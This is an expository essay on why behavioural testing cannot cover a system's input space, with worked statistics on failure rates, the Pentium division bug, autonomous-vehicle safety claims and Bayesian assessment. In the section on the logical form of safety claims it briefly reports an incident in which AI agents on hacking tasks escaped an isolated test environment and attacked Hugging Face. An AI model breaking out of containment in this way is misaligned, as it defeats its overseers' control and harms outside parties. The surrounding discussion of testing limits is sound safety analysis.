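# When behavioural testing cannot cover a system's input space

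## Why tests can never try every input

Behavioural testing, or black-box testing, means judging a system only by what it does. A tester supplies an input and decides whether the output is acceptable, without examining how the system produced it. Developers check most ordinary software this way, as well as automated cars and language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer text with text. A system's input space is the set of all inputs, or sequences of inputs, that it could receive. For almost any system worth testing, this set is far too large for testers to try every input. They try a few, and someone then has to judge what the results show about the rest.

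### What counts as one input

Conventional programs are the easiest case. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines a test as a single value that produces a single run, and assumes that the same value always produces the same result. Many programs don't behave this way because they keep data from earlier inputs. For these, Frankl and colleagues count the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as one input. They admit that this is a little artificial, but it works, and it applies to cars and chatbots too. Inputs also include more than what a user types. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) counts configuration settings, database contents, device states and sensor readings among the things that can change what a program does.

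For an automated car, one input is everything its sensors have delivered since the drive began. A pedestrian who walked behind a parked van four seconds ago is part of the input even though no current camera image shows her. For a language model, one input is all the text the model receives before it replies, including the developer's instructions, the user's latest message and every earlier turn of the conversation. A question asked at the start of a chat and the same question asked after twenty friendly turns are different inputs, and the model may refuse one and answer the other. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so a model can fail on an input only some of the time.

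In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that language models acting as agents, which use tools and keep notes for themselves, should be judged on a whole trajectory of tool use, memory and delegation. They also point out that an agent that keeps its memory between sessions is no longer the same test article a week later, even if nobody has announced a change to it.

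### How large the spaces are

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives an early calculation of how long it would take to test every input. Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 1.8 × 10^16, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds. Testing this one component on every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

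Computers have become much faster since, but the added speed is of limited help. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years. A thousand machines running in parallel would finish in about seven months, which is just feasible with enough money and time. With a third 32-bit integer, the same machines would need 2.5 billion years.

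Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A billion machines, each running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, would have tried about 4 × 10^35 of them. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 sensible prompts, and someone could also send the gibberish on purpose.

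A car's input space is larger still if one counts raw sensor data. A single one-megapixel colour image, at three bytes per pixel, can take about 10^7,200,000 different values, and a car receives many images a second. A coarser description of traffic reduces the number but still leaves too many cases to test. Twenty quantities, such as speeds, gaps and road friction, with ten values each make 10^20 situations. Simulating them all would take about 3,200 years at a billion runs a second, which is far faster than is realistic.

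Sometimes testers cannot even produce all the inputs. In *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider a tool that should warn whenever a C program may run forever. A complete test of its warnings would need every pair of program and input that never halts. They prove that no generator can cover that set, at least if one ignores limits on memory.

The size of a program's input space matters more because similar inputs can lead to different behaviour. Musa and Ackerman (1989) observe in *Quantifying Software Validation* that one bit out of thousands may be the only difference between an input that runs correctly and one that fails. A passing test therefore doesn't show that similar inputs will also pass, whereas an engineer who sees a beam hold ten tonnes need not test it again with nine.

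### The exceptional input

A short proof shows that test results alone cannot establish that a program is correct if any input is left untested. Suppose program A handles every input correctly, and a tester has tried some finite set T of inputs. Let x be any input not in T, and let program B do something wrong on x and exactly what A does on every other input. B is faulty, but it passes every test that A passes because the two programs give the same outputs on all of T. A verdict based only on the test results must therefore be the same for both programs, so it cannot be right about both.

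Choosing each new input based on all the earlier outputs does not help the tester. A and B return the same outputs, so the tester makes the same choices with both and stops at the same point, and x can be any input the tester never tried.

Dijkstra reached the same conclusion from his multiplier, writing that testing serves to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, that is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, and that passed tests rule out bugs on the inputs tested. For a deterministic function of one byte, 256 passed tests prove that it is correct. Bertolino and Strigini put it more carefully in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, saying that no testing procedure short of an exhaustive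 one can prove that a program has no faults.

Dijkstra's answer was to stop treating the program as a black box. Anyone who can read the code of program B will find the line that singles out x. This advice is hard to apply to language models. Richard and colleagues note that developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of the most advanced models, and that this is why evaluation relies so heavily on watching their behaviour.

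The remark rests on a difference in logical form, which Kang and Kim (2026) spell out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. "This program never does the forbidden thing" is a claim about every input and every number of steps. Its denial is only that a bad input exists, so one example proves it. Kang and Kim prove, under mild conditions, that any automatic search for violations that stops after a computable number of attempts will find none in infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it is trained. They illustrate the point with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that, by the company's account, had passed testing and validation. The agents chained together several previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

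Theorems about halting and undecidability assume unlimited memory, but real machines have a finite amount. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle a checker could go through every state the machine can reach, and the finished check would be a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, about 10^2466, which is far too many to check.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no checker can take a shortcut on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker clears it and does nothing if the checker objects. Any checker that answers before the program's running time is up will be wrong about it. A checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must therefore spend on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. This program is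 deliberately constructed as a worst case. Such trouble was rare among the 2.2 million random programs Pérez-Acle tried, and the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

### Profile, failure rate, oracle, coverage

If tests cannot establish that a system never fails, we have to make a weaker claim that tests can support. Four terms help state that claim.

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. A cash machine's profile might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance enquiries and 5% PIN changes.

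The failure rate is the probability of failure per input (or per mile, or per hour) under a stated profile. Suppose the cash machine always gets withdrawals and enquiries right but botches one PIN change in a hundred. Its failure rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000 transactions. Now the bank asks all its customers to change their PINs, and for a week PIN changes make up half the traffic. The failure rate rises tenfold although nobody has touched the code. In general, if p(x) is the probability of input x under the profile and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on x, the failure rate is

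r = Σ p(x) f(x),

with the sum running over the whole input space. A failure rate without a profile is therefore an incomplete statement.

An oracle is whatever determines whether an observed output counts as a failure, be it a rule, a program or a person. To check a division, for example, one can multiply the quotient by the divisor and see whether the result is the original number. A crash can be counted as a failure without any specification, since nearly everyone agrees that programs should not crash. Barr and colleagues note that where no automatic check exists, a person must judge the output, which is slow and expensive. It is easy to decide whether a car has hit something, but it may take a doctor to decide whether a chatbot's medical advice was acceptable.

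Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. If a program has 40 branches and the tests run through 36 of them, branch coverage is 90%. The items could also be traffic situations or types of attack. Even full coverage of the list doesn't mean the tests have covered the input space, because a branch can work on the one input that a test sent through it and fail on a billion others.

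### One chip, many failure rates

In 1994, Intel's main processor, the Pentium, turned out to make division errors. It looked up the digits of each quotient in a table that was missing five entries. Intel had noticed the error internally that summer. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently while summing the reciprocals of twin primes, and made it public in the autumn.

When operands were chosen at random, the Pentium's division fault gave an inaccurate result for about one pair in nine billion, according to Gwennap in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*. This estimate agreed with more than a trillion test divisions at Intel. Yet anyone with a spreadsheet could produce the error at will by dividing 4195835 by 3145727 and multiplying the result by 3145727. The answer should be 4195835, but the faulty chip returned 4195579. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, looked for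 ordinary-looking data that the chip handled badly and found it in small whole numbers reduced by one millionth.

| What the chip divides | How often the result is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of numbers | 1 in 9 billion | Gwennap |
| Spreadsheet data, as IBM modelled it | 1 in 100 million | Gwennap |
| Numbers divided by values just under 3, such as 2.9999995 | 1 in 200,000 | Gwennap |
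| Integers below 100, each less one millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |
| 4195835 by 3145727 | every time | Gwennap |

Every row describes the same chip under a different profile, so companies with opposite interests could reach very different figures. Intel assumed 1,000 independent divisions a day and told spreadsheet users to expect one error in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold competing processors, assumed 4.2 million divisions a day on numbers more likely to trigger the error, and arrived at one error every 24 days. Gwennap sided mostly with Intel, because a spreadsheet repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates, so IBM had counted the same cases many times. But he advised engineers to get a corrected chip and told mathematicians to distrust the results they had already computed.

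Pratt also argued that engineers don't write tests for a table entry they believe is unreachable, so a test suite can run every case on its list and still miss a fault in a case the list omits. He thought random inputs were more likely to reach the omitted cases.

Average-case safety is measured by the failure rate r under a given profile. Worst-case safety is measured by the largest value of f(x) over all inputs or, for a system that always treats an input the same way, by whether any failing input exists. The formula above connects the two. If a profile puts all its probability on the worst input, the failure rate equals the worst case, so a worst-case guarantee amounts to an average-case guarantee under every possible profile. A low average failure rate protects only the common inputs, because p(x) f(x) can never exceed r. If r is one in a million, an input that makes up a thousandth of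 all traffic fails at most one time in a thousand, but an input that makes up a billionth of the traffic could fail every time.

Which question matters depends a good deal on who picks the inputs. Few spreadsheet users look for bad divisors, so the average failure rate was the right concern for most Pentium owners. Some language model users do look for prompts that cause failures. Once one of them posts a prompt that works, it is no longer rare, and the usage profile behind the earlier failure rate is out of date. Severity also matters, because a wrong fifth digit and a death each count as one failure in the rate unless someone separates them.

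### Three ways to choose the tests

When a system has too many possible inputs to test, testers can draw inputs at random according to the operational profile, which describes expected use, and count the failures to estimate how often the system will fail in service. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing, and report that only a small minority of industrial organisations did it. It can give a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the profile used in the tests matches actual use.

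Most testers prefer to search for failures, so that someone can repair them, by trying boundary values, overloads or whatever else they suspect will break the system. The results of such a search can't be used to estimate how the system performs in ordinary use. Fifty failures found this way may all be ones that no customer would ever encounter. Frankl and colleagues show with simple models that the method best at finding failures can leave a program less reliable than plain sampling would, if the repair effort goes to trivial faults.

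Testers can also divide the inputs into classes and try a few members of each, to check whether the system copes with every kind of situation they have thought of. Scenario lists for cars work like this, and so do lists of harmful topics for chatbots. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that one member can stand for its class only if all the members succeed or fail together. Testers can't know that about a class unless they already know where the faults are. Hamlet and Taylor show that establishing perfect classes amounts to proving the program correct, which makes the tests superfluous. They found that with imperfect classes, the method inspires little more confidence than random testing. They still defend it for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random sampling would never find them before users do. A class defined around a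 feared failure directs at least some tests at it.

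## How many miles or queries a failure-rate claim needs

When testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, the best result they can get is a long run without a failure. Such a run is evidence of a low failure rate, and testers can calculate how low with simple algebra.

If a system fails on each trial with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails one time in a hundred will get through 100 trials about 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. 300 clean trials are stronger evidence, because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through them less than 5% of the time.

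The confidence C in the claim that the failure rate is below p is one minus the probability of such luck:

C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence

n ≈ 3/p

At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A failure during the run doesn't rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more miles or queries. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

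The 95% means that if many testers applied the method to many systems, the true failure rate would be below the computed limit at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that one particular system has a 95% probability of being below its limit. Calculating that probability requires some view of how good the system was likely to be before considering the test results.

### What the rule takes for granted

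The trials have to be independent. If a program makes three million prompts by inserting different names into 500 templates, and the model's success depends mostly on the template, the test is closer to 500 trials than to three million.

The system also has to stay the same, both during the test and afterwards. If a developer repairs a fault halfway through, the clean trials from before the repair count only for the old system. A tester also cannot start again after every failure and report only the final clean run. A system with a failure rate of 3/n has about a one in twenty chance of a clean run of length n, so a tester who kept starting again would get one after about twenty attempts without improving the system.

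Finally, the inputs have to match the operational profile, and the oracle has to detect failures. If it misses half of them, the true limit is twice the computed one. If it misses a whole category of failure, such as medical advice that sounds right but is wrong, the test gives no limit for that category.

### Three million clean answers

Suppose a developer sends a language model three million queries that represent ordinary use, and every answer is acceptable. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below one in a million at 95% confidence. If the model then receives a billion requests a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day without exceeding that limit.

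To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion answers without a failure, which is three days of the model's entire traffic. In general, if a system has passed n tests without a failure and will receive N requests, the upper limit under the rule is 3N/n failures. If the number of tests is one hundredth of the number of later requests, the limit is 300 failures.

Running three million queries is practical, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Judging the answers is harder. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. A second model could do the grading, but it can make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people have about 3,000 false alarms to check, which is manageable. Missed failures are worse because nobody reviews them, and the limit of one in a million depends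 on how reliably the grader catches them.

### Road deaths

Human drivers are quite safe per mile, which makes it hard to show that a machine is safer. In 2013, Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their death rate could be compared with that figure.

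If the cars killed nobody, the rule gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough, but few people would accept that level of confidence as proof that a car is safe.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a death rate to within 20%. A count of x random events is uncertain by about √x, so at 95% confidence the relative error is 1.96/√x. Reducing this to 0.2 requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive.

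Their last calculation assumes that the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. After about 5 billion miles and about 43 deaths, the expected result lies exactly on the threshold of statistical significance, so there is only an even chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion.

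| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The table's calculations assume that the human rates are fixed and exactly known, which makes the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock point out that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars improved.

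They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. One is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference in frequency. But the largest mileage figures also depend on the choice of a 20% improvement. The miles required fall quickly as the improvement grows, and a fleet that cut deaths by 95% would have an 86% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

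### Aircraft software and reliability growth

Aviation has stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil airliners. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

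*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every 10^10 hours on average, so a single copy on a test bench would be expected to run for 1.14 million years before failing. Ten copies would need 114,000 years to produce the first expected failure, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. A proper test would take longer still, because one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

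Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years if a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

One objection is that engineers remove faults as they test, so the final program should be much better than the one they started with. Reliability growth models are meant to account for this improvement. They fit a curve to the times between successive failures and extrapolate it to estimate the repaired program's reliability without restarting the tests.

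Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and assumed, generously, that the trend would continue. A flight computer with ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. On the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and the last would take an expected 340,000 years to cause a failure. For the other five programs, the expected time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

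Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early on. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. After the 40th failure in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

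Repairs can also introduce new faults, and a growth curve contains no information about the latest repair. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 takeovers by human drivers. After correcting the models for past bias, their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. If the latest software update made the cars far more dangerous, the forecast would not change until the next failure. Takeovers are also a poor measure of safety, because a driver who has come to trust the car may fail to intervene when needed.

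### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

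| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Injury claims became testable first because injuries are far more common than deaths, and because the difference between Waymo and human drivers turned out to be large. Distinguishing 183 crashes from 1,024 doesn't require billions of miles. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller of the two groups, so it doesn't matter much that human drivers have covered far more miles than Waymo.

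Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which is enough to show convincingly that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show the same for crashes with serious injuries. At human rates it would have had about 56 injury crashes, and it had about seven. It had no crashes with serious injuries, so its reduction in that category is listed as 100%. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

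An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found much the same overall. The researchers read the reports on 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, since companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths. In Austin their overall crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

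### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. It counts fatal crashes together with those that caused serious injuries.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their sample. In the same cities and years, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes on ordinary streets over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet as safe as human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. It would have none about a third of the time, so the result is encouraging but only weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

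At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. If Waymo had none or one, the difference would be statistically significant at the 95% level, but if it had two, it would not. The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies only three deaths over that distance. Even a record of no deaths would then not quite be enough, because the distance is just short of the 275 million miles that the rule requires. The two rates differ partly because the national one counts people killed on all American roads, while the other counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

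A claim that Waymo's cars are much less deadly than human drivers may therefore be close to testable, but measuring their death rate precisely would take much longer. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that it was driving over four million miles a week. At four million, it would take 42 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%, assuming it equals the human rate, and longer if the cars are safer. A growing fleet would get there sooner.

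A fall in serious injuries doesn't establish an equal fall in deaths, because deaths may come from a different mix of crashes. An equal fall is plausible, since Waymo's cars don't speed and have no drunk drivers. Nearly all of this driving took place on city streets, and both comparisons exclude freeways.

### Software updates and the choice of benchmark

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines all its software and hardware releases. Waymo's reasons are that recent driving makes up most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too little for statistics. Researchers who study safety features such as automatic braking also commonly combine versions. The combined record is good evidence of how Waymo's cars have performed over the years, and some evidence that the company knows how to choose its releases, but it puts no strict limit on the failure rate of a newly installed release.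 At four million miles a week, a release would have to stay unchanged for well over a year to accumulate 275 million miles.

The human benchmark also depends on many choices. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police figures for the whole urban area, and remove Waymo's minor incidents instead. Each approach changes both sides of the comparison, which helps explain why the overall reductions in injury crashes are so similar, at 82% and 81%. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, but Waymo seems to have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers whichever one is used. Even a deliberately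 unfair comparison, which sets Waymo's own count of its injury crashes against the lower human rate that Teoh and colleagues used for all the cities together, puts Waymo 55% below human drivers.

Both benchmarks include people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe". They also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without any better driving. Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, so airbag crashes are a useful check, and these also fell by 82%.

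A failure-rate claim also needs a definition of failure. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in the smaller sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver had run into the Waymo in 13 of 15 such two-vehicle crashes. But Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would leave out such a crash if nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo's behaviour had helped cause it.

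### Starting from ignorance

All the limits so far come from test results alone. But engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Test results then shift probability towards the rates that make those results more likely, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. Unlike the earlier kind of confidence, the posterior gives the probability that this system's failure rate is below a given limit.

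Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should conclude from a clean run with no prior knowledge at all. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. In their formula, complete ignorance amounts to treating every possible rate as equally credible. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is then

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 95% chance of running for another 53. The language model that gave three million good answers has a 50% chance of failing within the next three million, which take about four minutes at a billion requests a day.

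Someone with no prior knowledge who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failure. A Bayesian calculation can reduce the testing time that Butler and Finelli described only if the assessor starts with good reasons for confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by having essentially believed it before testing.

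### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, which is more than most engineers can justify. They might be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets its design target". To turn that statement into a full prior, a statistician has to add details that no evidence supports. When the data contain few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

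Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation then uses whichever complete prior is least favourable to the safety claim.

In their main example, a manufacturer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which gives a target rate ε of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before any road tests, the assessor believes with probability θ = 0.9 that the cars meet this target. The assessor tests a much weaker claim, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with a death rate below p = 1.09 per 100 million miles.

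Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The 90% can lie anywhere at or below the target, and the prior least favourable to the manufacturer after a clean record puts all of it exactly at the target. Safer cars would be slightly more likely to produce a clean record, so the record would raise their probability more. The other 10% goes just above p, because cars that barely fail the claim take the longest to expose by testing. No probability goes between ε and p, because any there would help the manufacturer.

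Only two possible failure rates remain, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true after n miles without a death:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Before testing, the odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply them by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. If the assessor starts 10% sure that the cars meet the target, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure.

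This saving depends on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people must also be at least 90% sure that they are as safe as people. The 69 million miles only raise this from 90% to 95%. If the assessor had started at 95%, the formula would have required no driving. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the original target, however long the test.

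Deaths during testing change the picture a great deal:

| Deaths observed | Claimed limit, per 100 million miles | Classical method | Bayesian, all rates equally likely | Conservative, 90% prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million miles | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 0.872 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

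The classical figures in the lower two rows come from a test against the human rate of 1.09, which is easier to meet than the claim in the second column. The two Bayesian columns are directly comparable, and they show that conservative inference can require far more driving after a death.

This is because the least favourable prior changes after a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can be safer than one death in 10^15 miles, since a tyre can always burst. After one death, the least favourable prior puts the assessor's 90% at this limit, where a death would have been almost impossible. The death is then strong evidence against the cars being as safe as the assessor believed. By their formula, a manufacturer that had shown human-level safety with 69 million clean miles would need about 1.56 billion miles in total to show it again after a single death. The result now depends strongly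 on the assumed limit of 10^-15 deaths per mile, which had no effect while the record was clean.

The method also handles software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe. The old miles then count in full, and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the original 90% belief was about the old version and only partly carries over to the new one.

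Zhao and colleagues show that the prior giving the lowest probability of meeting a failure-rate limit differs from the prior giving the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other may think the result is cautious when it isn't.

### Where a strong prior could come from

If a company's method has always produced sufficiently reliable systems, the next one will probably be reliable too. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no prior knowledge of the success rate, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds, so eight successes in eight projects give 90%.

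It is hard to establish that the earlier projects succeeded. To show at 95% confidence that one earlier car met the target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, the classical rule would require 27.5 billion miles without a death. Eight such cars would need 220 billion miles, and a company with that much evidence would hardly need the prior. The earlier products must also resemble the new one in relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

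Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but a proof may contain mistakes, and the formal description it relies on may omit something important about the system or its surroundings. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, with the output chosen by vote. This helps, but the benefit is limited because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining such evidence with a good track record and a long test without failures, and expected the combination to be somewhat better than any one of them alone.

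For cars, Zhao and colleagues hope to rely on a separate safety system that is much simpler than the main driving software. It might only have to bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Engineers could build it without machine learning and check it by conventional methods, and if it worked, many errors in the main software would no longer lead to accidents. This seems the most promising basis for a strong prior, but the safety system still has to detect danger in time, and each update to the main software can change the situations the safety system has to handle. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous cars was an unsolved problem.

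The same approach is harder to apply to language models. No simple program can reliably tell good medical advice from bad, though a simple filter can block a list of forbidden words. A chatbot also has no safe stop that works for every request, because refusing to answer someone in an emergency can do harm.

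## Scenario libraries for automated driving

Most driving is uneventful, so a long test drive gives little evidence about how an automated car handles the few seconds in which a crash could happen. Developers therefore also test chosen scenarios. A scenario is a description of a traffic situation that unfolds over time, such as another car moving into the lane ahead, and a scenario library is a collection of them. Engineers can run a scenario repeatedly in simulation or on a closed track, without waiting for it to occur on the road.

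### Where the scenarios come from

A library starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive. A car built for motorways in daylight needs no scenarios with cyclists at junctions. Developers first write the ODD in words and later turn it into measurable limits, so "light rain" might become "up to 2 millimetres an hour". The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls a mismatch between the two versions a major source of gaps in specifications.

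Much of the current method comes from a German project called PEGASUS. According to DLR's *PEGASUS*, the economics ministry funded the project, which ran from January 2016 to June 2019. Carmakers and researchers worked on a system that would drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Elektroniknet's *Project Pegasus* describes how they combined data from field tests, driving simulators and accidents in one database.

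The project also needed a common way to describe a situation. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes the six-layer model as the core of the project. The layers are the road, signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information such as maps.

For scenarios involving other moving road users, engineers worked backwards from possible collisions. They asked which side of the automated car another vehicle could hit, and where that vehicle would have started. The resulting catalogue is short and orderly, but it omits cases where the car runs off the road without another vehicle being involved.

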